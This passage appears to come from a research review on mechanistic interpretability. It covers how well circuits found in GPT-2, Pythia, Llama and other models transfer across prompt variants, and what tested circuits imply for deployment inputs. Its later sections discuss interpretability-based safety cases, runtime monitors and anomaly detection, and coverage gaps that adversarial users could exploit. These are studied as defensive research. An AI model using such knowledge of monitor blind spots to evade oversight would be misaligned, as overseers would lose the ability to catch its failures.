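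The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them are the same change in all three models, from names to letters in the indirect-object task, as in "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person". The shortfalls ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. The change also puts "Person" before each letter and at the end of the prompt, so a model could use what followed "Person" earlier. A fourth pair, in Llama, compared sentences about three people with sentences that add a remark about the recipient. The other three involve the last position in a list of eight boxes.

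### From the first box to the eighth

For those lists, the researchers kept the format fixed and changed only which box the question was about. These are the faithfulness scores in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Box in question | That box's own circuit | First box's circuit | Eighth box's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Second | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Third | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
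| Fifth | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Sixth | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Seventh | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Eighth | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth box, the native circuit scores 0.93 and the first box's circuit scores 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full results give 0.80.) The first box's circuit still scores 0.68 on the seventh box, so most of the loss comes at the eighth, and testing only the first seven would have given a researcher little warning of it.

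The circuits for the first and last boxes share the fewest edges, which the three retrieval mechanisms don't obviously predict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position dominates at both ends of a list, so these two circuits should be similar and the middle ones should differ. Different heads might carry "first" and "last", or the model might find the last box partly because it is closest to the question. To check, a researcher could repeat the swaps between prompts with only the first box's circuit intact and see which of the three signals still works.

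The table also shows a weakness in how the count defines failure. The eighth box's circuit scores 0.96 on questions about the third box, which counts as a failure because the native circuit scores 1.08. But a perfect match with the model scores 1, so the imported circuit is closer. This pair of boxes is one of the seven that failed both ways.

### What a one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues suggest that in the 86 one-way pairs, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Llama's indirect-object circuits fit the first explanation. On sentences with two people, the three-person circuit scored 0.98 and the two-person circuit scored 0.90. On sentences with three people, the two-person circuit scored only 0.57, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. The harder, three-person variant apparently needs everything the two-person variant needs and more.

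Other one-way results have more to do with the scoring. In Qwen, the circuits for lists of two and three boxes each scored 0.82 on the other's prompts. The transfer from two boxes to three counts as a success because the native three-box circuit scored only 0.41, which is easy to match, but the reverse counts as a failure because the native two-box circuit scored 1.11. The circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, which also counts as a successful transfer even though it is almost double the model's own effect.

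Transfer also worked in only one direction between the two name orders that gave separate clusters of indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small. The circuit for sentences with the wrong name first scored 0.55 on the other order, close to the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit. The other order's circuit scored 0.52 on sentences with the wrong name first, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those sentences. This is some evidence that the circuits differ in function, but the circuit that failed to transfer was also mediocre on its own prompts.

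The noise estimate leaves out variation from the circuit search itself, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but not the prompts on which they found each circuit. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant's data had an edge overlap of only 0.58, barely more than the median of 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways. The median for pairs that transferred only one way was 0.55, so overlap alone again does little to predict transfer. Some failures could therefore depend on which of several interchangeable routes the search happened to keep. Finding several circuits for each variant, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for rare and common words, would show how often a circuit fails even on its own variant.

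### Whether a limit of 5 percent favors failure

Fixing the size of circuits can make transfer fail even when the mechanism is the same. Suppose two variants depend on the same 8 percent of edges, but the edges' order of importance differs between them. If each circuit keeps only the top 5 percent for its own variant, the two circuits will contain different edges, and each may do worse on the other's prompts. At 8 percent, the circuits would be identical. At 100 percent, every circuit is the full model and scores 1, so all the shortfalls disappear. Li and Subramani also measured higher consistency between prompts, 98.0 percent instead of 88.6, when they enlarged each prompt's circuit from 10 to 30 percent of the heads and MLPs.

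But a limit of 5 percent isn't especially strict. Hanna and colleagues worked with 1 to 2 percent in GPT-2 small. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges, so 5 percent allows some 50,000, and the mixed circuit handled two tasks within that limit. A generous limit makes transfer more likely to succeed, because a circuit can include edges that its own variant doesn't need but another does. A limit that is too small for the native circuit also makes success easier, because it lowers the score a transferred circuit has to match, as with Qwen's lists of three boxes.

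The 5 percent limit therefore probably produces some false failures and some false successes, and we can't tell from the published counts which are more common. Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness at sizes from 0.1 to 100 percent, but classified the pairs only at 5 percent. It would be fairer to enlarge each native circuit until it reaches a faithfulness of, say, 0.9 on its own variant, and then report how many more edges it needs to reach 0.9 on the other. This would distinguish circuits that need a few more edges from those that have to double in size.

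### Grouping prompts before the search

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. For each prompt, their version scores every edge and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99 percent of the total score. It compresses the resulting pattern to 20 numbers, groups similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. The algorithm isn't given the task or variant that a prompt belongs to.

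The method worked well on mixtures of tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. Within tasks, the researchers looked first at the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. All the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-tracking prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups. The circuits separated less clearly than the prompts. Different circuits covered different variants in four of the seven cases, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two cases. For the pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

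The results within tasks also depended on the researchers telling the algorithm how many variants there were. Without that number, it typically made ten groups where there were two or three variants. A separate group also doesn't imply a separate mechanism. In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all prompts from the simplest sequence-completion variant formed their own group, although the circuits for all three variants transferred to each other. The groups are based on edge scores, which can differ for prompts that the model processes in the same way. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

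Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort prompts by whether a proposed explanation works on them. They link two prompts if swapping the relevant activation between them has the predicted effect in both directions, then look for a set in which at least 98 percent of pairs are linked. They tested this on a small model trained to compute "(A and B) or C". One activation seemed to represent the final answer, but swaps gave the predicted result only about 78 percent of the time. The prompts on which it worked were mostly those where "A and B" was false and the answer therefore equaled C, so the activation could have represented C alone. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which new prompts belong to the set, which gives a way to check where an explanation holds before relying on it. The method needs an explanation to start from, and it uses only prompts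 that the model answers correctly.

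## Subject–verb agreement and greater-than: circuits that mostly carried over

The circuits for subject–verb agreement and for completing a span of years with a later year have carried over to new wording better than most of the circuits for indirect objects and entity tracking. In both tasks, the exceptions help show what the circuits' components respond to.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

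Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how Pythia-1B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Their prompts put a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", and each prompt has a partner that differs only in the subject's number. The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the subject, ten MLP neurons in layers 1 to 12 are active on plural nouns and nearly inactive on singular ones.
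2. At the last token, an attention head in layer 13 brings in the subject's number.
3. At the same token, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to that number. Three of them favor the right verb form and five oppose it.

Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with a gradient-based estimate, added a few picked by hand, and pruned the list from 21 to 18. They acknowledge making several judgment calls and don't consider the circuit complete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

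Their main measure is sufficiency. They run the model on one prompt, give the circuit its activations from the partner prompt, and calculate

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_partner)

G is the average log ratio of the probabilities of the two verb forms. It is 3.48 on the original prompts and −3.48 on the partners, so on the original prompts the right form is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The swap lowers G to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 percent. Swapping the head and every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions raises sufficiency only to 88 percent.

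Unlike faithfulness, this score is measured while the rest of the model runs normally on the original prompt. It shows that the circuit can control the verb, but not that the circuit could produce the verb without the rest of the model.

The circuit also changed during training, so an explanation that holds across many prompts can still fail on another checkpoint of the same model. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that point, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal, and half the effect required about 555 subject neurons. By the end of training, the layer-13 head had taken over, and about 31 neurons were enough for half the effect.

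### From the template to Wikipedia

Yao and colleagues tested the finished circuit on other templates, new words and 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| No distracting noun | The guard | 78% |
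| Wikipedia sentence | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
| New subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| New verbs | "runs" or "run" in place of "is" or "are" | 85% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Longer distraction | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The Wikipedia result is unusually direct evidence about text that no researcher wrote. But all 80 sentences begin with "The" and the subject noun, and most continue with a prepositional phrase, so they closely resemble the original template and include no questions such as "Are the keys in the cabinet?" Subjects like "the guard and the doctor" would be a harder test, because they need a plural verb but contain no plural noun for the ten subject neurons to detect.

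Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, tested subjects such as "Alice" and "Alice and Bob" in GPT-2 small. For "Alice", a circuit of 12 attention heads chose the right verb form 65 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the full model. For "Alice and Bob", an expanded circuit of 23 heads reached only 53 percent, compared with 88 percent for the full model. Africa distrusts the low scores because the search added heads one at a time and could miss combinations. The search also left out MLPs. The circuit needed 82 heads when the sentence opened with a word such as "Surprisingly", but that test used "walked" as the wrong answer instead of "walk", so it measured tense rather than agreement.

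In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, one of the agreement circuits favored the wrong verb form on another template. This is stronger evidence against a universal agreement circuit in GPT-2 small. The study ran the circuits alone, which is a harder test than the swaps in Pythia-1B.

### An adverb and a missing preposition

The model handles sentences like "The guard near the doctors often" well, with a G of 3.70. Swapping the circuit's activations lowers G to 0.56, which means the model still slightly prefers the original verb form. Some of the information about grammatical number must therefore reach the prediction through components outside the circuit.

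Yao and colleagues suggest that the final neurons may work only for predictions right after a noun phrase. The last word doesn't have to be a noun, since the circuit still scores 80 percent when the object relative clause ends in "liked", but in all the successful prompts the whole phrase containing the subject has just ended. The final neurons may respond to the subject's number only at that point, and adding "often" moves the prediction one word later. The attention head could also be responsible, because it works at the last token too. To separate the two explanations, Yao and colleagues propose keeping the earlier components fixed and searching for other neurons that respond to the subject's number after an adverb.

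The other exception was that activations transferred between templates better in one direction than the other. Activations from the three longer templates controlled the verb after "The guard" with a sufficiency of 85 to 93 percent, but activations from "The guard" reached only 53 to 59 percent in the longer templates.

This asymmetry has to come from the head or the final neurons, not the ten subject neurons. All four templates begin with the same two words, and a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so for a given subject these ten neurons have the same activations in all four.

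One likely reason is that the subject is the last token in the shortest template, so attention doesn't need to move its number there. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the much smaller Pythia-70M used attention to move the number to the last token for agreement over a distance, but used a route that needed no attention on one dataset. Another possible reason is that Pythia-1B's head also picks up the subject's number from the preposition, which the shortest template lacks. Either would weaken the head's signal on the shortest template, even though the model's preference for the right verb is strongest there. Yao and colleagues did not test these explanations.

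### One direction for English and Spanish

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studies subject–verb agreement in Google's Gemma 2B, using sentences with a relative clause. In both English and Spanish, the most important attention head is head 7 of layer 13 (the same number as Pythia's head, by coincidence). Its output differs between singular and plural subjects mainly along one direction. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to this signal. The neuron promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and singular forms such as "is" and "has" when its activation is negative.

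To check whether the two languages use the same signal, the researchers found the direction using only English sentences, then added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This switched the model's verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the model. But the researchers chose the strength of the change using separate examples, so the result doesn't show that the natural signals are equally strong in both languages.

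The later stages of the circuit differed more between English and Spanish. The MLP in layer 17, which contains neurons specific to languages other than English, contributed more in Spanish. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a head with a similar role, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the number of the Spanish verb only when the subject was plural. The Spanish sentences also had the same structure as the English ones, so the test didn't cover other sentence structures.

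Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared 29 languages in five model families. The attention heads that mattered for the task were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar between those languages and ones whose verbs don't. The heads used for English were more like the first group's in the third person singular, the only case in which regular English verbs change. They conclude that whether languages share heads depends on whether they require the same grammatical operation. Their prompts asked for verb forms directly, in the style of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", and they warn that the findings may not carry over to ordinary sentences.

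### A later year than 1732

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For this example, the score is the total probability the model gives to two-digit endings above 32, minus the total it gives to the others. The average score over 10,000 such prompts was 81.7 percent.

In the greater-than circuit, seven attention heads pass the start year to the last token, and the last four MLPs use it to raise the probability of later years. Each neuron favors some end years for some start years, and none does the whole comparison alone. The ten most important neurons in one MLP add up to a rough version of greater-than, much as narrow rules combine in the arithmetic studies. The score was still 72.7 percent when everything outside the circuit received activations from prompts with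 a start year ending in 01, but it fell to −36.6 percent when the circuit received those activations instead.

Hanna and colleagues then tried the circuit on other prompts. The last column gives the share of the model's behavior that the original circuit reproduced.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 favors | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | Larger numbers, correctly | 98.8% |
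| The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | Larger numbers, correctly | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | Larger numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |

For the number sequence, adding one more MLP and two heads raised the share to 90.3 percent, so the model seems to use an extended version of the same circuit.

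*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-2 small processes year spans and price ranges in similar ways. Two attention heads alone improved the model's score on both tasks, and one of them belongs to the 2023 circuit. But the method averages over paraphrases before ranking components, so it is designed to find what different wordings share.

### Larger numbers where smaller ones belong

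When GPT-2 has to fill in the start year of a war that ended in 1732, it favors impossible later years such as 1745, and the circuit produces the same error. The list of components carries over to these prompts very well, but the description "computes greater-than" doesn't, because the prompts don't require a larger number.

Faithfulness scores don't detect this problem, because a circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes scores well. Testing on the original template doesn't help either, since "find a year after the start year" and "continue with a larger number" give the same answers there. A researcher who believed the first description would expect the model to avoid later years when asked when a war started. An accurate description has to include the conditions that activate the mechanism, including those where its output is wrong.

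The circuit is also active on random sequences of four-digit numbers, which call for no particular order. GPT-2 usually continues short sequences with a number larger than the last one, but this tendency disappears once sequences reach about 20 numbers. But the circuit plays no such role in "1732 is smaller than 17", where a larger number would be right and GPT-2 instead relies on other components and repeats 32. The greater-than description is therefore too narrow in some cases and too broad in others. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and a general ability to compare numbers.

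Tokenization limits the task further. GPT-2 usually treats years in the 20th century and multiples of 100 as single tokens, so Hanna and colleagues excluded them. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about spans that start in years like 1939, although users are more likely to ask about those than about 1732. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, three models in the billion-parameter class completed 99.6 percent of greater-than prompts correctly. Llama-3-8B scored 0 percent in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), because it splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token and was presumably never trained on "17" followed by another two-digit token. That score reflects the prompt's format, and the model may well be able to compare years.

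### Why these circuits might reach so far

Agreement and year spans may have circuits that work on many kinds of prompts because both are common in training text, depend mainly on one cue (the subject's number or the start year), and have few competing cues. By contrast, a sentence about Mary and John contains two possible answers, and the model could choose between them by position, repetition or grammatical role. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies compared tasks on the three properties.

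The evidence is mixed. The greater-than circuit had much smaller worst-case errors than the indirect-object and docstring circuits that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested, which fits the hypothesis. But agreement does have competing cues, and Pythia-1B's remaining errors occur when the distracting noun differs in number from the subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found that models do worse on some agreement constructions than on others, which may mean they rely on specific patterns instead of one general rule. Agreement circuits transferred well between rare and common nouns in experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, but noun frequency is different from construction frequency.

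The tests may also have been easier. In Pythia-1B, the rest of the model stayed intact during the swaps. The greater-than circuit contains four whole MLPs, so it would appear to transfer even if two prompts used different neurons within them. Researchers could check this by running the 18-neuron circuit alone, testing the indirect-object circuit with swaps, and looking for shared neurons within the four MLPs.

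A researcher could test the role of competing cues by adding a second date, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732, long after the plague of 1651, to the year 17", and comparing its effect with that of an equally long phrase without a date. If the second date lowers the circuit's faithfulness more than the dateless phrase does, competing cues limit how well the circuit generalizes. Testing the role of frequency requires training new models. Researchers could train small models on text that differs only in its number of year spans, select models that perform equally well on the original template, and compare how well their circuits transfer to prices and number sequences.

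## What a tested circuit says about inputs nobody tested

Researchers learned that the greater-than circuit also works on watch prices by testing it on prompts about them. Users of a deployed model will send prompts that nobody has tested, and some researchers hope to use a well-tested circuit to infer something about how the model handles those too.

### From tested prompts to deployment

The hope rests on a short argument:

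1. On the tested prompts, a known circuit produces the behavior.
2. The model uses the same circuit on deployment inputs.
3. The behavior will therefore persist in deployment.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seemed safe in training will be safe in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that mechanistic interpretability could help developers build safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the most ambitious version, a claim that no mechanism in the model would make it deliberately behave badly. Supporting that claim would require explaining the whole model, which is far more than finding a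 circuit for one task.

Tests on templates support only step 1, and sometimes they don't support even that. Rai and colleagues found indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small with three search methods, and the circuits from one method scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the variants they were found on. Step 2 is a claim about coverage. Tests on one template provide no evidence for it, and transfer tests provide evidence only for the variants they include. Step 3 also needs care, because a mechanism can persist where its output is wrong, as when GPT-2 gives a war a start year later than its end year.

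Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that results on tested prompts don't by themselves justify general claims. Suppose a researcher changes some activations and a model starts refusing harmful requests. They argue that this shows the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Likewise, ablating a circuit shows an effect only for the prompts evaluated and the kind of ablation used. They want researchers to state the conditions under which a finding should transfer.

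*Scaling Monosemanticity* also says that an analysis must hold on inputs unlike those it came from before it can give any confidence. It reports two encouraging observations, which it calls very preliminary. Features found using only text also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. These observations concern when a feature is active, not what a circuit does with it.

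### What 1,049 samples can bound

For inputs of the tested kind, the statistics are simple. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples a researcher needs to put a limit on a circuit's large errors. Their target is the 99th percentile, the error that only one input in a hundred exceeds. With a margin of 0.005, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,049 inputs independently and measure the circuit's error on each, for example as KL divergence from the model's output.
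2. Sort the errors and go to the position 99.5 percent of the way up, which is the 99th percentile plus the margin. Here that is the 1,044th smallest error, or the sixth largest.
3. Use this error as the upper bound.

The bound is too low only if five or fewer of the 1,049 errors exceed the true 99th percentile. About ten should exceed it on average, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5 percent, so the bound holds with 95 percent confidence. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes 1,736 draws. These numbers don't depend on the model's size or the number of possible prompts.

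The result requires independent draws, but the million pairs in their main experiment reuse the same prompts and so are not independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which lowers the confidence for this bound to about 93 percent. The bound also does not limit how bad the remaining 1 percent of errors can be.

A circuit's test results cover only the distribution the researcher sampled. The indirect-object dataset contains eight objects, so even a million independent draws would provide no evidence about a ninth. The circuit already did badly on romantic objects, which were in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect larger discrepancies on untested inputs, and ask what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

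### Adding the inputs outside the sample

Suppose a circuit explanation fails on at most 1 percent of inputs of the tested kinds, and 5 percent of deployment inputs are of other kinds. Nothing is known about those, so the explanation could fail on all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%

More testing on the same templates reduces only the first term. Even with no failures on those templates, the bound would still be 5 percent. Showing that the explanation fails on at most a fifth of the other inputs would help much more, lowering the bound to 1.95 percent.

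The calculation assumes that the tested kinds occur in the same proportions in deployment as in the test. If all the failures come from one kind of sentence that makes up 1 percent of the test but 10 percent of what users write, the failure rate on tested kinds rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that other inputs make up 5 percent of the total, which nobody knows in advance. When users are trying to make the model misbehave, that share could be close to 100 percent, because they look for unusual prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a circuit which explains average behavior may miss a pathway that is active only on such prompts.

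A better sample would therefore help more than a larger one. The same statistics apply to prompts drawn from a deployed model's logs, as long as a researcher can recognize which prompts involve the task and can ablate components without a matched counterfactual. They could also apply to kinds of prompt instead of single prompts. Under uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, the largest of 59 independent errors is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence. If a circuit held on 59 kinds of prompt drawn at random from the logs, in proportion to their use, it would probably hold on kinds that make up at least 95 percent of use. Researchers have chosen their variants by hand, so the number they tested doesn't support such a conclusion. Logs also go out of date as people find new uses for a model.

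### Does a stable circuit predict success?

Another approach is to look inside the model for something that shows how well it will do on other inputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes measuring how much a model's circuit changes between parts of a task. The idea is that a model that uses a separate method for every length of number must fail beyond some length, because its capacity is finite, while a model that uses one method for all lengths might not.

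Sun gives every edge a score instead of deciding which edges belong to the circuit:

c(e) = average of [L(model with edge e ablated) − L(model)]

L measures performance, and the full list of scores is a "soft circuit". Sun compares two soft circuits by ranking the edges in each and correlating the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, for example by number of digits, and averages the correlation over randomly drawn pairs of subtasks. If there are several ways to divide the task, Sun uses the lowest average. A model is ε-circuit stable if that average exceeds ε.

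The first case study is addition in Gemma-2-2b. Each number has one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect the sum. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

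In the second case study, phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. When "not" was the only operator, adding parentheses should have changed nothing, but the model used measurably different circuits and its performance fell by 40 percent. With both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer, and the circuits again differed, but performance stayed about the same. More stability is therefore not always better, and researchers have to know which subtasks should share a method. In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Their accuracy and circuit stability both rose when they reasoned in writing before answering.

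These are correlations on inputs that Sun had already tested. Calculating the soft circuit for eight-digit problems requires eight-digit problems, and anyone who has those can check the model's answers directly. It would be stronger evidence if circuits for short numbers could predict which longer ones the model gets wrong. For the sports statements, Sun split the data at random and acknowledges that the score then partly measures variation between samples. Circuits with different edge scores can also perform the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words. Sun considers this a strength of the measure, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is less simple and should generalize less well.

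### Predicting errors from internal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could use a variable that a model relies on for familiar prompts to predict when its answers to changed, unfamiliar prompts are wrong. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Their best method is counterfactual simulation. In the indirect-object task, the variable is the position of the right name, which is either first or second. The method has four steps:

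1. On familiar prompts, find the directions in the residual stream that carry the variable, using interchange interventions.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record what those directions contain.
3. Copy that content into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how consistently their answers change to the name in the indicated position. The more consistent the change, the more likely it is that the answer to the new prompt is right.

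If the new prompt's answer is its first name, the familiar prompts should now produce their first names too. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt. The researchers compared it with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations at the last token. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

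| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Is a price within a range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, different solved examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
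| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten such changes. The probe had done about as well or better on several tasks with familiar prompts, so a good score on those prompts didn't show which method would still work after the change. Many activations predicted errors on familiar prompts, but few still did after the change, and most of those helped produce the model's answer.

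This is the best evidence so far that knowing a mechanism helps with new inputs, but its scope is narrower than that of the argument from testing to deployment. Every change kept the task the same, and the researchers had to know in advance which variable the task depends on. The advantage was small on the exam questions, where they knew only that the questions shared a multiple-choice format. The method also checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on each new input, which step 2 of the argument assumes.

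### Simplified models that diverge outside the training data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) provide the main opposing evidence in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})", then simplified the second attention layer, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its queries and keys varied most. Like a circuit, the simplified model is a reduced version of the original that is supposed to behave the same way.

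With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A different simplification, in which each position attends only to its highest-scoring match, failed in the opposite way. It was faithful except on strings with deeper nesting than any in training, where it did slightly better than the original. A simplified model can therefore make the original look worse or better than it is, and its score on familiar inputs doesn't show which. (The original indirect-object circuit likewise did better than GPT-2 small when both names occurred more than once.)

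They repeated the test on four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified models were again less faithful on the unfamiliar languages. After they simplified one attention head, which resembled an induction head, agreement with the original model on names that had already appeared in the code was 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in the other languages. But simplified models were not visibly less faithful on Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

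One explanation is that a feature can account for little of the variation on ordinary inputs and still be essential on harder ones. A method that keeps only the strongest features would then discard it without changing the original score. A circuit search that removes edges with small average effects could likewise discard an edge that is essential on harder inputs.

The two studies are compatible because they use their simplified accounts for different purposes. Friedman and colleagues replaced part of the model and tested whether the rest behaved as before. Huang and colleagues left the model intact on the new prompt and used one internal variable to detect errors. A partial account of a mechanism can be good enough to detect errors even if it can't replace part of the model.

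### Proofs over a region of inputs

Sampling can always miss an input, so *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also presents a method for finding circuits that provably match the full model on every input within a small distance of some reference examples. A verification program searches this region for any input on which the outputs of the circuit and the full model differ by more than a set tolerance. A component can be left out only if the program proves that no such input exists.

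In image-recognition networks for the CIFAR-10 dataset, circuits chosen by testing sample images passed this check 46.5 percent of the time, and in the worst of four datasets they passed 9.5 percent of the time. Circuits built with the verifier always passed and were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

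These are small vision models, and the paper notes that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art ones. Language adds another problem, because a small change to a token's vector usually corresponds to no text, whereas a small change to an image's pixels gives another image. A paraphrase changes many vectors by a lot, so a proof that covers only small changes would leave out the rewordings that matter here. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions proofs of accuracy bounds for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, which took great effort, and considers formal verification of large, general systems well beyond current methods.

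### Checking each input as it arrives

A developer who can't show in advance that a circuit covers all inputs could check during use whether the model is relying on it. Circuit loading could serve as this check in arithmetic, since low loading almost always meant a wrong answer. Suppose a monitor in the earlier example flags 80 percent of the inputs of untested kinds and sends them to a person. At most 1 percent of all inputs would then be of an untested kind and go unflagged, and the upper bound on failures without a warning would fall from 5.95 to 1.95 percent.

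The 80 percent is also a claim about inputs nobody has tested, so the monitor has the same coverage problem. The problem may be easier to solve for the monitor, because it only has to detect that something is unusual, without predicting what the model will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection and says it could work even without a good description of each mechanism. But it would need a reliable way to find the boundaries between mechanisms, and current methods identify active features instead.

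A monitor also has to check the components outside the circuit. The docstring circuit's failures showed that these components can carry a parameter name to the output.

Even a good monitor can raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Huang and colleagues tested their methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model is wrong 4 percent of the time, and a monitor catches 90 percent of its errors but also flags 10 percent of its right answers, only about 27 percent of the flagged answers are wrong. Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute, because each new prompt requires an additional run for every familiar prompt in the comparison.

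### Why attribution graphs cover one prompt

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to an output and how they influenced each other. Researchers can make one for almost any prompt, so attribution graphs might seem to avoid the problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one from a substitute network like the one Anthropic's researchers used to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

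On its own, the substitute network only roughly matches the original model. The largest version for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention weights at their values on that prompt and add a correction for every remaining error. The outputs then match exactly, but only because of corrections made for that prompt. The researchers compare this to approximating a curve near a single point. They describe their graphs as locally valid and say their goal is an account that holds globally.

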